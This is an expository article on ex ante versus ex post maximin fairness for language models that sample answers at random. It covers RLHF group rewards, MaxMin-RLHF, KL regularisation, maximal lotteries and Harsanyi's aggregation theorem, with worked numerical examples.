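# Ex ante and ex post welfare for language models that answer at random

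## Background: expected reward and realised answers

Ex ante and ex post welfare are two ways of judging a decision that involves chance. Ex ante welfare depends on people's prospects before the draw, and ex post welfare on what they have after it. Economists and philosophers developed the distinction for lotteries over goods and burdens. It also applies to large language models, because the software that runs a model usually picks each answer at random from the many the model could give. Those answers can be good for a group of people on average even when the one actually given does nothing for them.

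### Policies and group rewards

A policy is the rule by which a model gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. After a model is pre-trained on a large body of text, developers shape its policy further, and the standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on good answers written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a number. Finally, developers train the policy to raise its expected reward, less a penalty, called KL regularisation, for straying from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned one.

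Reward models mostly rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that an annotator prefers response y to response z depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Equal rewards give an even chance, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 per cent.

A single reward model treats annotators as interchangeable. When annotators disagree because they want different things, fitting one reward to all their comparisons determines how much each person's wishes count, without anyone openly making that decision, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on a minority, using GPT-4 to play the annotators of two groups. When the groups were the same size, one reward model predicted their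 preferences with 67 and 70 per cent accuracy. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy was 72 per cent for the majority and 42 per cent for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

Their remedy is to learn a group reward for each group, a number that measures how well a response satisfies the group's members. The algorithm needs no group labels. It assigns each annotator to the group whose reward model best explains their choices, refits the models, and repeats. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, assume instead that the developer knows which party each comparison came from. Either way, the developer has several rewards for every response and needs a rule for combining them.

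### Three responses and two groups

A welfare function turns the rewards or utilities of all parties into one number for ranking options. The two that matter most here are the sum and the minimum. Under the sum, a large gain to one group can outweigh a smaller loss to another. The minimum depends only on how the worst-off group fares, and writers often call it egalitarian or Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls.

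Suppose a prompt asks for advice on a quarrel between two siblings. Group 1 wants a plain verdict on who is in the right. Group 2 wants both sides of the matter and no verdict. Response a is all verdict, response b is all balance, and response c does a little of each. With the reward of group 1 written first, the three responses are worth

a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (0.4, 0.4).

Response c is a compromise response, meaning a single response that gives every group a middling reward. Here it leaves each group rather less than half satisfied.

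A policy that gives a and b a probability of one half each is a lottery, a probability distribution over responses from which the software draws one. Before the draw, each group's expected reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 it would get from the compromise. After the draw, one group has 1 and the other has 0, so the realised minimum is always 0.

Zhong and colleagues use nearly the same example, with a compromise worth 1/2 to each party, to show why it matters who made which comparison. If the developer pools the comparisons, every pair of responses splits the annotators evenly, so a single reward model provides no basis for preferring the compromise to either extreme. They argue that an egalitarian rule selects the compromise if the two parties' rewards are kept separate. This is right for single responses, but an even lottery over the extremes also gives each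 party an expected reward of 1/2, so a rule based on expected reward ranks the lottery and the compromise equally. If the compromise is worth 0.4 instead, the egalitarian rule favours the lottery when applied to expected rewards and the compromise when applied to realised answers.

### Averaging before or after the minimum

Ex ante maximin averages first and takes the minimum afterwards. It chooses the policy whose lowest expected group reward is highest, so the quantity it maximises is

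min over g of E[r_g],

where r_g is the reward of group g and E is the average over the policy's draw. Ex post maximin reverses the order. For each response it looks up the reward of whichever group fares worst, and it chooses the policy for which the average of these figures is highest:

E[min over g of r_g].

The table gives both values for four policies, along with the expected sum of the two rewards and the lowest reward any group might receive.

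| Policy | Expected rewards | Ex ante value | Ex post value | Lowest possible reward | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always c | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| a or b, even chances | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c 90%, a 5%, b 5% | (0.41, 0.41) | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.82 |

MaxMin-RLHF is a form of ex ante maximin. Its objective is the lowest of the groups' expected rewards, less the KL penalty, and each round of training updates the policy in favour of the group with the lowest expected reward at that point. The expectation is over prompts as well as responses, so a policy could also score well by favouring group 1 on some prompts and group 2 on others, with no randomness in any answer. The example holds the prompt fixed, which isolates the effect of drawing the response at random.

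Blair and Larson (2025) use both ex post and ex ante welfare in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, where a language model writes a statement meant to be acceptable to people with different opinions. They score a single statement by the utility of the person who likes it least. When the method produces a distribution over statements, they consider each person's expected utility and require that no coalition could use its proportional share of the probability to make its members better off.

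The ex post value of a policy can never exceed its ex ante value. This follows from the concavity of the minimum: the minimum of an average is at least as large as the average of the minimums. To see it step by step, take any response y and any group h. The lowest reward that y gives to anyone is no greater than the reward it gives to h. Averaging over the policy's draw preserves the inequality, so E[min over g of r_g] ≤ E[r_h]. Since this holds for every h, it holds for the group with the lowest expected reward, and therefore

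E[min over g of r_g] ≤ min over g of E[r_g].

The two sides are equal exactly when the same group is worst off, or tied for worst off, under every response the policy may give. For example, in an even lottery over a and c, group 2 never does better than group 1, and both sides equal 0.2. The two sides differ only when the worst-off group changes from response to response, because each group's good draws then make up for its bad ones in the average, while every response may still leave some group badly off.

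The order also affects what a decision-maker can achieve. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, study where to build a facility when people report their own locations and each bears a cost equal to their distance from it. Because these are costs rather than rewards, the maximum replaces the minimum and the inequality reverses. If two people live a distance of 2 apart and a coin toss decides at whose location the facility is built, each has an expected cost of 1, but one of them always bears a cost of 2. For people along a line, they show that a coin toss between the two outermost locations minimises the largest expected cost and gives nobody a reason to misreport. No rule that keeps people honest in this way can guarantee an expected largest cost of less than one and a half times the optimum.

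### Floors, and two meanings of "ex post"

A floor is a minimum reward that every response the model may give, however rare, must provide to every group. Ex post maximin averages over draws, so a rare bad answer lowers it only slightly. A policy that respects a floor of 0.3 has an ex post value of at least 0.3, but the converse is false. The last policy in the table has an ex post value of 0.36, not far below the best possible, yet it guarantees nothing to either group.

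With a single prompt and a free choice of policy, the two standards agree, since always giving c yields both the highest ex post value and the highest floor. Under KL regularisation they no longer agree. As Halpern and colleagues set out, the ideal solution of the penalised problem multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by an exponential function of its reward, so every response that the reference model might give keeps a probability above zero. Suppose the reference model gives a, b and c equal probability, and the developer maximises the lowest group reward with a penalty weight of 0.1. The trained policy then gives c about 96.5 per cent of the time and a or b otherwise. Its ex post value is 0.386, and it satisfies no floor above 0.

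Authors use "ex post" for either standard. In *Fair Prophets*, Dütting, Feldman and Molina (2026) use it for the expected value of the realised minimum. So do Barak and Talgam-Cohen, who add that they do not mean a requirement on every outcome. In *Randomized Online Fair Division*, Chen and Long (2026) reserve the term for such a requirement and call the average of the realised minimum "expected realized fairness". They want both standards because, when goods arrive one at a time and each must be allocated immediately, ex ante fairness is easy (giving everything to one person picked at random achieves it), while no algorithm can guarantee any positive level of the fairness measures they study in every outcome. *Algorithms and Learning for Fair Portfolio Design* (2020) uses "ex post" in a third sense, for the choice of one fixed set of products without a lottery. To avoid confusion, it is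 safer to call the guarantee a "floor" and keep "ex post maximin" for the average.

### Why the sum is different

When welfare is the sum of the groups' rewards, the order of adding and averaging does not matter, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. For the even lottery over a and b, adding the expected rewards gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Adding first gives a total of 1 for either response, so the average is also 1. For the same reason, the sum does not depend on how the chances of a reward are divided between the groups. Always giving a scores 1, the same as the coin toss, even though group 2 has no chance of a reward if the answer is always a and an even chance with the coin toss. The economist Peter Diamond objected to summing welfare on these grounds.

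The gap appears even with a mild concern for the worse-off group, well short of the minimum. Dütting and colleagues work with a family of welfare functions governed by a number α, which runs from the average (α = 0), which ranks options as the sum does, through the geometric mean (α = 1) to the minimum as α grows without limit. At α = 1/2 the even lottery scores 0.5 if one averages the rewards first and 0.25 if one applies the welfare function first. At α = 1 the scores are 0.5 and 0. The compromise scores 0.4 either way at every α. A judge who applies the welfare function to realised rewards prefers the compromise from about α = 0.24 upwards, while a judge who applies it to expected rewards prefers the lottery at every α.

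### The assumption of a common scale

Taking a minimum across groups is meaningful only if their rewards lie on a common scale, so that 0.4 represents the same degree of satisfaction for group 1 as for group 2. Comparison data alone do not determine this scale. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, only differences between rewards affect the fit, so adding a constant to all of a group's rewards leaves the fit unchanged. Liu and colleagues note that practitioners must either normalise the rewards or treat them as purely relative.

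The choice of constant does not affect how responses rank for a single group, but it can change the result of maximising the minimum across groups. Adding 0.5 to every reward of group 2 changes the example to a = (1, 0.5), b = (0, 1.5), c = (0.4, 0.9). Ex post maximin now selects a instead of c, and ex ante maximin selects a with probability three quarters instead of one half. The sum ranks the three responses as before. This agrees with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, which classifies maximin as requiring levels of welfare to be comparable between people and the sum as requiring only comparable units.

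The units of reward are also unreliable. In the formula, the size of a reward difference is based on how consistently annotators choose one response over the other, and Whitfill and Slocum (2025) object in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that consistency is a poor guide to importance. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula would give the two improvements the same size. The same problem could arise between groups if one chose consistently on trivial matters and the other chose inconsistently on matters that were very important to it.

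Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgements of how much annotators would pay for the better of two responses. Models trained on these figures predicted held-out judgements with a squared error 56 per cent lower than models trained on the comparisons alone. This is good evidence that comparisons lose information about strength of preference. It does not establish how to compare strength of preference between people, because Whitfill and Slocum suggest aligning annotators by dividing each person's figures by the standard deviation of those figures, which simply stipulates a common unit.

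The example assigns 1 to each group's favourite response and 0 to its least favoured. This convention is natural, but it implies that both groups have the same amount at stake, which is doubtful when an answer is a matter of taste for one group and of health for the other. A different convention can remove the conflict. Adding 1 to every reward of group 2, for example, makes response a worth (1, 1), which is the best choice under both ex ante and ex post maximin.

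## Why maximin over expected rewards favours randomised policies

In the example of the quarrelling siblings, ex ante maximin ranks an even lottery between the verdict a = (1, 0) and the balanced answer b = (0, 1) above the compromise c = (0.4, 0.4). More generally, the rule favours randomising when groups want different things and no single answer serves them all well enough. Simple linear programming gives the size of the possible gain and the number of responses the lottery needs.

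### What lotteries add

Plot each response as a point whose coordinates are the rewards of the groups. A policy that always gives the same response can reach only these points. A policy that gives each response y with probability π(y) has the expected rewards

E[r_g] = Σ_y π(y) r_g(y) for each group g,

and these are a weighted average of the points. As the probabilities vary, the averages fill the convex hull of the points, the smallest region that contains them all and has no dents or holes. For two responses the hull is the line between them. For a, b and c it is a triangle, and c is the corner nearest the origin. The midpoint of the opposite edge is (0.5, 0.5), which is better than c for both groups.

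Ex ante maximin selects the point in the hull with the highest minimum coordinate. It treats the midpoint the same as a single response worth 0.5 to everyone, because it depends only on a lottery's average rewards. Allowing lotteries adds options and removes none, so the highest attainable minimum cannot fall.

### The linear programme

Finding the best policy is a linear programme, a problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints:

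maximise t
subject to Σ_y π(y) r_g(y) ≥ t for every group g,
Σ_y π(y) = 1, and π(y) ≥ 0 for every response y.

Here t is a level of expected reward that every group reaches, and the programme finds the highest t that the responses allow. This maximum, V, can also be written in another form that is often easier to work with.

Begin with the fact that the smallest of several numbers is also their smallest possible weighted average, reached by putting all the weight on the smallest number. If λ stands for a set of non-negative weights on the groups that add up to 1, then

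min over g of E[r_g] = min over λ of Σ_g λ_g E[r_g].

The developer's problem therefore has the form of a zero-sum game. The developer picks a response, an imaginary opponent picks a group, and the developer scores that group's reward. Both may randomise, the developer with the probabilities π and the opponent with the weights λ. John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that in such a game it makes no difference which side commits to its probabilities first, so the maximum over π and the minimum over λ can change places. Once the weights come first, the developer faces an ordinary weighted sum, and some single response is always best for that. The result is

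V = min over λ of max over y of Σ_g λ_g r_g(y).

In the example, if group 1 has weight λ and group 2 has weight 1 − λ, the weighted sums are λ for a, 1 − λ for b and 0.4 for c. The largest of these reaches its minimum, 0.5, at λ = 1/2. This also proves that no policy can improve on the coin toss. With equal weights, no response scores more than 0.5, so no average of responses does either. The lower of a policy's two expected rewards cannot exceed their average, so it is at most 0.5.

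If the developer must choose a single response, the best worst-case reward is max over y of min over g of r_g(y), which is 0.4. Randomising raises it by 0.1, to 0.5.

With k groups, some optimal lottery uses at most k responses. An optimal point must lie on the surface of the hull, because from any interior point one could raise every group's expected reward at once. The surface consists of flat faces with at most k − 1 dimensions, and by Carathéodory's theorem any point on such a face is a weighted average of at most k of the original points. Two groups therefore never need a lottery over more than two responses, however many the language model can produce.

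For two groups the probabilities are easy to find as well. Suppose the optimal lottery mixes response y, which is better for group 1 than for group 2, with response z, which is better for group 2 than for group 1. It gives y the probability

(r_2(z) − r_1(z)) / [(r_1(y) − r_2(y)) + (r_2(z) − r_1(z))],

which makes the two expected rewards equal. The more lopsided response gets the smaller chance. The number of people in each group appears nowhere in the formula, so a group with a tenth of the users has the same claim on the lottery as a group with the other nine tenths.

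### When a single response is enough

Randomising is strictly better only when no single response gives every group at least V. Suppose the compromise is worth x to each group instead of 0.4. The largest weighted sum at λ = 1/2 is then the larger of 0.5 and x, so V is also the larger of 0.5 and x. The compromise ties with the coin toss when x = 0.5 and beats it when x is larger.

The threshold falls as the number of groups rises. If each of k groups has a favourite response worth 1 to its members and 0 to everyone else, an even lottery over the favourites gives each group an expected reward of 1/k. With ten groups, a bland answer worth 0.15 to everyone is better than the lottery by the ex ante standard.

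These thresholds apply to a compromise that serves the groups equally. The unequal compromise c = (0.7, 0.55) gives both groups more than the coin toss does, but ex ante maximin still favours mixing it with b, which is better for group 2. Giving c about 87 per cent of the time and b otherwise raises the lower expected reward, group 2's, from 0.55 to 0.61, and reduces group 1's from 0.7 to 0.61.

More generally, if exactly one group is worst off under a response, and another response would give that group more, then moving a little probability to the other response raises the lowest expected reward. A single response can therefore be optimal only if no alternative would give its worst-off group more, or if two or more groups tie for worst off. Neither condition is likely to hold when the menu is a short list of distinct answers, so ex ante maximin will usually require some randomisation.

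A rich menu can change this, because a language model can give many responses between a full verdict and none. Suppose the blends of a and b trace a curve from (1, 0) to (0, 1). If the curve bulges outwards like a quarter circle, the middle blend gives each group about 0.71, and no lottery does better. If it sags inwards, as √r_1 + √r_2 = 1 does, the middle blend gives each group only 0.25, and a coin toss between a and b is twice as good in expectation. The choice between compromise and lottery therefore depends on whether half of what a group wants is worth more or less to it than half the reward, which is an empirical question. For example, an explanation of medium difficulty may suit beginners and experts fairly well, but a partial verdict on a family quarrel may satisfy nobody.

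### Why ex post maximin needs no lottery

Write m(y) for the lowest reward that response y gives to any group. The ex post objective is

E[min over g of r_g] = Σ_y π(y) m(y),

which is linear in the probabilities. A weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it, so always giving the response with the highest m(y) is optimal. When several responses tie, the developer may randomise among them but gains nothing by doing so. In the example m is 0 for a, 0 for b and 0.4 for c, and the policy that always gives c is the only optimum.

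The ex ante objective is concave in the probabilities instead of linear, so a mixture of two policies can score higher than either, as the coin toss between a and b does. Any welfare function applied to realised rewards, not only the minimum, gives an objective that is linear in the policy, so some single response maximises it. Randomising can be strictly better only if the welfare function is applied to expected rewards.

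### Two sources of randomness under KL regularisation

Developers rarely solve the problem in this pure form, because they also penalise the policy for straying from the reference model. With a penalty of weight β, ex ante maximin becomes

maximise over π: min over g of E[r_g] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) measures how far the policy has moved. The same argument carries over. Replace the minimum over groups by the minimum over weights λ. The objective is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, and a later extension of the minimax theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to change places in this case too. For any given weights, what remains is the standard problem with the single reward Σ_g λ_g r_g, whose solution multiplies the reference probabilities by an exponential function of that reward. The optimal policy is therefore

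π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(Σ_g λ*_g r_g(y) / β),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and λ* is the set of weights that minimises β log Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(Σ_g λ_g r_g(y) / β). For ex post maximin the derivation is shorter. The lowest reward m(y) is already a single number for each response, so the solution is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(min over g of r_g(y) / β).

The formulas differ only in the exponent, which contains a weighted sum of the groups' rewards in the ex ante case and their minimum in the ex post case. This difference has a large effect on the probabilities of a, b and c, which the table gives for a reference model that assigns all three equal probability. In that case, λ* puts half the weight on each group.

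| β | Ex ante optimum (a, b, c) | Ex post optimum (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34, 0.34, 0.31 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 |

At β = 0.1, the ex ante optimum gives each group an expected reward of 0.48, but the lower of the two realised rewards averages only 0.06. The ex post optimum gives each group an expected reward of 0.40, and the lower realised reward averages 0.39.

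Both policies are random, but under the ex post objective all the randomness comes from the penalty and vanishes as β shrinks, whereas under the ex ante objective a lottery over a and b remains however small β becomes. In this example the penalty makes the ex ante policy look less like a coin toss, because it keeps some probability on the compromise. Varied answers from a trained model are therefore no evidence that its developer used a fairness objective that favours lotteries. A better test is to retrain the model with a smaller penalty and see whether the variation between the groups' favourites persists.

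The reference model matters too, since models often start out closer to one group's wishes. Suppose the reference gives a with probability 0.8 and b and c with probability 0.1 each, and keep β = 0.1. The ex ante optimum shifts the weights to about 0.40 for group 1 and 0.60 for group 2. This exactly offsets the reference model's tilt towards a, so a and b each get probability 0.47. The ex post optimum gives c with probability 0.86, a with 0.13 and b with less than 0.02. Most of its bad draws fall on group 2, because the ex post objective depends on how low the worst reward is, regardless of which group receives it.

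A policy could also take turns, giving a for half of the sibling-type prompts and b for the other half. Ex ante maximin alone ranks this equal to tossing a coin for every answer. The expected rewards are the same, but the coin toss has a lower penalty. Taking turns fixes the answer to each prompt, which gives a KL divergence from the uniform reference of log 3, or about 1.10, while an even mixture of a and b has a divergence of log 1.5, or about 0.41.

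### MaxMin-RLHF and its successors

MaxMin-RLHF brought this objective to language models in 2024. In each round, Chakraborty and colleagues update the model in favour of the group that is currently worst off, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

In the siblings example, these updates should move the policy away from the compromise. A policy that starts with equal probabilities for a, b and c gives each group an expected reward of 0.47. Each update raises the probability of responses that are worth more to the selected group than its current expected reward, and lowers the probability of those worth less. Since c is worth only 0.4 to either group, it loses probability whichever group the algorithm selects, except for what the penalty restores.

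It is harder to say whether anything like this happened in the published experiments. The smaller test used GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews. Of the simulated annotators, 80 per cent preferred positive reviews and 20 per cent preferred short ones. Training on a single reward produced reviews that were very positive but longer than the minority wanted, whereas MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was better for the minority, but the two groups' preferences did not conflict. The paper's data show that the majority was nearly indifferent to length and the minority to sentiment, so a short, positive review satisfied both. In the terms used above, a response worth roughly (1, 1) was available, so there was no need for a lottery.

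The larger test used the seven-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B and three pairs of groups with more strongly opposed wishes. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers to 50 prompts with the original Tulu2-7B's answers, once from each group's viewpoint. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won. In each pair, the group listed first was the majority at 10:1.

| Wishes of the two groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, groups 1:1 | Single reward, groups 10:1 |
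|---|---|---|---|
| Clear to a schoolchild / clear only to a PhD student | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Concise / complete with all background | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly and funny / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points compared with a single reward trained at 10:1, without lowering the majority's win rate. Each figure is based on 50 prompts and has a sampling error of roughly 7 points, so the small gains for the majority could easily be noise. The minority's gain is more credible because it appears in all three pairs.

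The wishes conflict in at least two of the pairs. An answer can't be easy for a schoolchild to understand if only a specialist could follow it, and it can't be both friendly and unfriendly throughout. Ex ante maximin could favour a lottery when wishes conflict in this way. We can't tell from the win rates whether the policy found one, because they are averages. A policy that wrote for children half the time and for specialists the other half could have the same win rates as one that aimed every answer between the two, or one that chose the style by topic.

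The averages do support the weaker conclusion that some of the improvement was common to both groups. If the groups had disagreed about every comparison, their win rates would have added up to 100 per cent. For the first pair they add up to 117.5, so both groups must have preferred the trained model's answer in at least 17.5 per cent of cases. To find out about the rest, an experimenter could draw several answers to each prompt, score every answer with both group rewards, and report the average of each answer's lower score next to the lower of the two groups' average scores. The gap between these figures will be small if the policy compromises and large if it mixes extremes.

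Later work has kept the objective and addressed other weaknesses. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review test with minorities of different sizes and found that MaxMin-RLHF served the two groups about equally well only once the minority share reached about 20 per cent. MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward only to that group's comparisons, and a small group supplies too few to fit it well. They instead learn features of good answers from everyone's comparisons and fit only the weights on these features separately for each group.

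In their own version of the film-review task, with a minority of 1 per cent, this raised the minority's mean score from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 under a maximin policy trained on the true rewards. They also tested school mathematics problems, where the two groups' preferences conflict more sharply. The majority's score depended mostly on brevity, and the minority's mostly on elaborate, step-by-step reasoning. With a minority of 5 per cent, the minority's mean score rose from 0.14 to 0.29. With a minority of 20 per cent, it was slightly higher under the older method, at 0.30 compared with 0.27.

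Such estimation errors affect lotteries because the probabilities depend on the levels of the rewards. Adding 0.5 to all of group 2's rewards, as in the earlier discussion of scales, raises the probability of choosing *a* to three quarters. If the extra 0.5 is an overestimate, group 2's true expected reward falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Mukherjee and colleagues also judge success by averages, so their results do not show how often their policies randomise.

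Lee, Cho and Park (2026) also train against an adversary in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, but they do not require one policy to treat every user alike. Their method, MAESTRO, writes the user's priorities into the prompt, for example 80 per cent harmless and 20 per cent helpful. During training, the adversary shifts towards the priorities the model currently serves worst. In tests on dialogue and summarisation with up to three objectives, MAESTRO reached the best range of trade-offs on most tasks and took less than half the training time of the fastest alternative.

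The adversary in MAESTRO resembles the weights λ in the derivation above, but it gives the model no reason to randomise, because the priorities are part of the prompt. The objective for each prompt is then a weighted sum, which some single response maximises. The model can give the plain verdict to users who ask for one and the balanced answer to users who ask for balance. The incentive to randomise arises only when people with different wishes send the same prompt and the model cannot tell them apart, or when a single answer must serve them all.

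### When random decisions help the worst-off group

The derivation shows that lotteries can help, but not how often they do in realistic problems. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, examine this for yes-or-no decisions such as granting a loan. They distinguish the decision-maker's utility, such as a bank's profit, from the utilities of the people affected. A deterministic policy approves everyone whose predicted chance of repaying exceeds a threshold, while a stochastic policy makes the probability of approval rise smoothly with the prediction. For both kinds of policy, they trace the best attainable combinations of profit and fairness. They use two measures of fairness: the expected utility of the worst-off group, which they call Rawlsian, and the size of the differences between groups, which they call egalitarian.

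Their central idea is again the convex hull. Thresholds produce a curve of attainable combinations, and mixing policies makes every combination in the curve's convex hull attainable. They conclude that under the Rawlsian measure, randomising helps only if the decision-maker gains much more from a good approval than it loses from a bad one, and its interests conflict with those of at least one group. Under the egalitarian measure, the first condition is enough.

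They tested this on two synthetic datasets and three real ones, covering loans, hiring and sepsis treatment. For each kind of policy, they calculated how much of the range between the worst and best combinations it could cover. Under the egalitarian measure, the gains from randomising were often large. With one rule for all applicants, coverage rose from 0.26 to 0.47 on the synthetic credit data and from 0.02 to 0.31 on data from the lender Home Credit. Under the Rawlsian measure, randomising gained almost nothing. On the German Credit data, with separate rules for men and women, coverage rose from 0.93 to 0.95, and on the Home Credit and sepsis data it was unchanged to two decimal places.

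The theoretical conditions are stricter than necessary, because randomising can help even when they fail. If a decision-maker is indifferent between a, b and c, the best deterministic option is c, with a worst-off reward of 0.4. The curve is then a single point, so it has no dent to fill, yet the coin toss still achieves 0.5. The proof in *First-See-Then-Design* shows that a mixture is at least as good as the straight line between two policies, but then treats that line as the most a mixture can achieve. With the minimum, a mixture can lie well above the line if the two policies leave different groups worst off.

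The Rawlsian gains are probably small for two reasons. First, in lending, the same group may be worst off under most sensible thresholds, so averaging before or after taking the minimum gives the same value. Second, a single threshold applies to thousands of cases, approving some people from each group and rejecting others, so much of the averaging happens without randomness. The same should be true of a language model judged over a wide range of prompts, some of which suit one group and some another. Lotteries help most when the groups prefer different answers to the same prompt, the good answers are few and distinct, and blends of them are poor.

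### Majority cycles, a separate reason to randomise

Some methods of training on human preferences lead to random policies even though they don't prioritise the worst-off group. The best known, Nash learning from human feedback, estimates what share of people prefer one response to another, for any two responses, instead of fitting a reward to the comparisons. It then trains the model to produce answers that a majority would prefer to those of any rival policy. In practice the rival is usually a version of the same model.

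For a fixed prompt and a finite list of responses, the ideal result is a maximal lottery, a term from social choice theory. Halpern and colleagues define it using the majority margin, which is the share of people who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses whose expected margin against every other distribution is at least zero. It is also an optimal strategy in a zero-sum game, and a linear programme can find it. The opponent in this game picks a rival response, whereas the opponent under ex ante maximin picks a group.

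Suppose one person ranks red above blue above green, another ranks green above red above blue, and a third ranks blue above green above red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Each colour loses to another, so the maximal lottery gives each a probability of one third. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this with Gemma 2 2b, a small model from Google, trained on 2,048 simulated comparisons to name a favourite colour. A Nash-type method returned each colour about a third of the time, while standard RLHF settled on one arbitrarily.

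When one response beats every other by majority, a maximal lottery gives it all the probability. In another of their tests, three people in five ranked blue above red above green, and the other two ranked red above green above blue. The Nash-type method almost always returned blue, while standard RLHF returned red, which was nobody's last choice. Maura-Rivero and colleagues count the blue result in favour of maximal lotteries, because they think alignment methods should follow the majority.

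Suppose group 1 contains 60 per cent of the users in the siblings example. Its members prefer a to both b and c, so a wins each comparison by 60 to 40. The maximal lottery therefore always gives a, and group 2 always gets 0. Ex ante maximin gives a and b equal chances whatever the sizes of the groups, because it depends only on how much each answer is worth to each group. The strength of preferences doesn't affect the maximal lottery, which depends only on how many users prefer one answer to another. Even if the compromise were worth 0.9 to both groups, the lottery would still always give a, because the majority would still slightly prefer a.

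*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the limit of no KL penalty, Nash learning produces a random policy if and only if no response beats all the others by majority. If there are no ties, the policy then mixes at least three responses, because with only two, one would beat the other and take all the probability. Ex ante maximin, by contrast, never needs more than two responses for two groups.

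They also show that the probability that one response beats all others approaches zero as the number of responses grows, and they present this as good for minorities, whose preferences would survive in the mixture. Their result assumes that people's rankings vary at random within certain limits. It does not cover a population split into two blocs, each with a single shared ranking. In that case the larger bloc wins every comparison, so no cycle can form and the smaller bloc gains nothing from the method's ability to randomise.

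The theoretical case for maximal lotteries also concerns the average person. Halpern and colleagues report that when each annotator supplies one comparison, Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average reward. An egalitarian objective needs more information, because one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is evenly and bitterly divided over them. Both produce an even split. Under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types of annotator, and a developer can then optimise any welfare function, including the minimum.

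## Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's objection

In 1955 John Harsanyi argued that a society that handles risk rationally and respects its members' preferences must rank its options by a weighted sum of their utilities. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that such a society would see no value in giving people a fair chance. He rejected the independence axiom, one of the premises of Harsanyi's argument.

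### The theorem and its premises

Harsanyi considered lotteries over social states, where a social state is a full description of how everyone fares. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state his theorem with three premises:

- Each person's preferences among the lotteries satisfy expected utility theory.
- Society's preferences satisfy it too.
- The Pareto principle links the two. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. If someone prefers one of them and nobody prefers the other, society shares the preference.

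People who satisfy expected utility theory choose as if they assigned each outcome a number, its utility, and preferred the lottery with the highest expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that such numbers exist whenever preferences meet four conditions. The first three are that the person can rank any two lotteries, that the rankings never run in a circle, and that a small enough change in the probabilities never overturns a strict preference. The fourth, the independence axiom, is that replacing one option in a lottery with an equally good one leaves the lottery equally good.

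Utilities in this sense come from choices among risky options. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates the method with someone who likes bananas most and coconuts least. A banana is assigned utility 1 and a coconut 0. If this person finds a strawberry for certain exactly as good as a gamble that gives a banana with probability *p* and a coconut otherwise, the strawberry's utility is *p*.

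From the three premises it follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, give or take a constant:

W = w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2 + … + w_n u_n.

Every weight is positive. Harsanyi's original version assumed only Pareto indifference, which leaves the signs of the weights open. Neither version implies equal weights, which require comparisons of utility between people and a further premise of impartiality.

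### Why the utilities add up

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof for two people is short. Set each person's utility at 0 for their worst outcome and 1 for their best, and set society's utility at 0 when both have their worst. Then compare two coin tosses:

- Heads gives person 1 an outcome worth u_1 and person 2 an outcome worth u_2. Tails leaves both with their worst outcomes.
- Heads gives person 1 the outcome worth u_1 and leaves person 2 with the worst. Tails gives person 2 the outcome worth u_2 and leaves person 1 with the worst.

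Each person has the same prospect either way, so by the Pareto principle society is indifferent. Since society ranks lotteries by expected utility,

½ W(u_1, u_2) + ½ W(0, 0) = ½ W(u_1, 0) + ½ W(0, u_2).

W(0, 0) is zero, and therefore W(u_1, u_2) = W(u_1, 0) + W(0, u_2).

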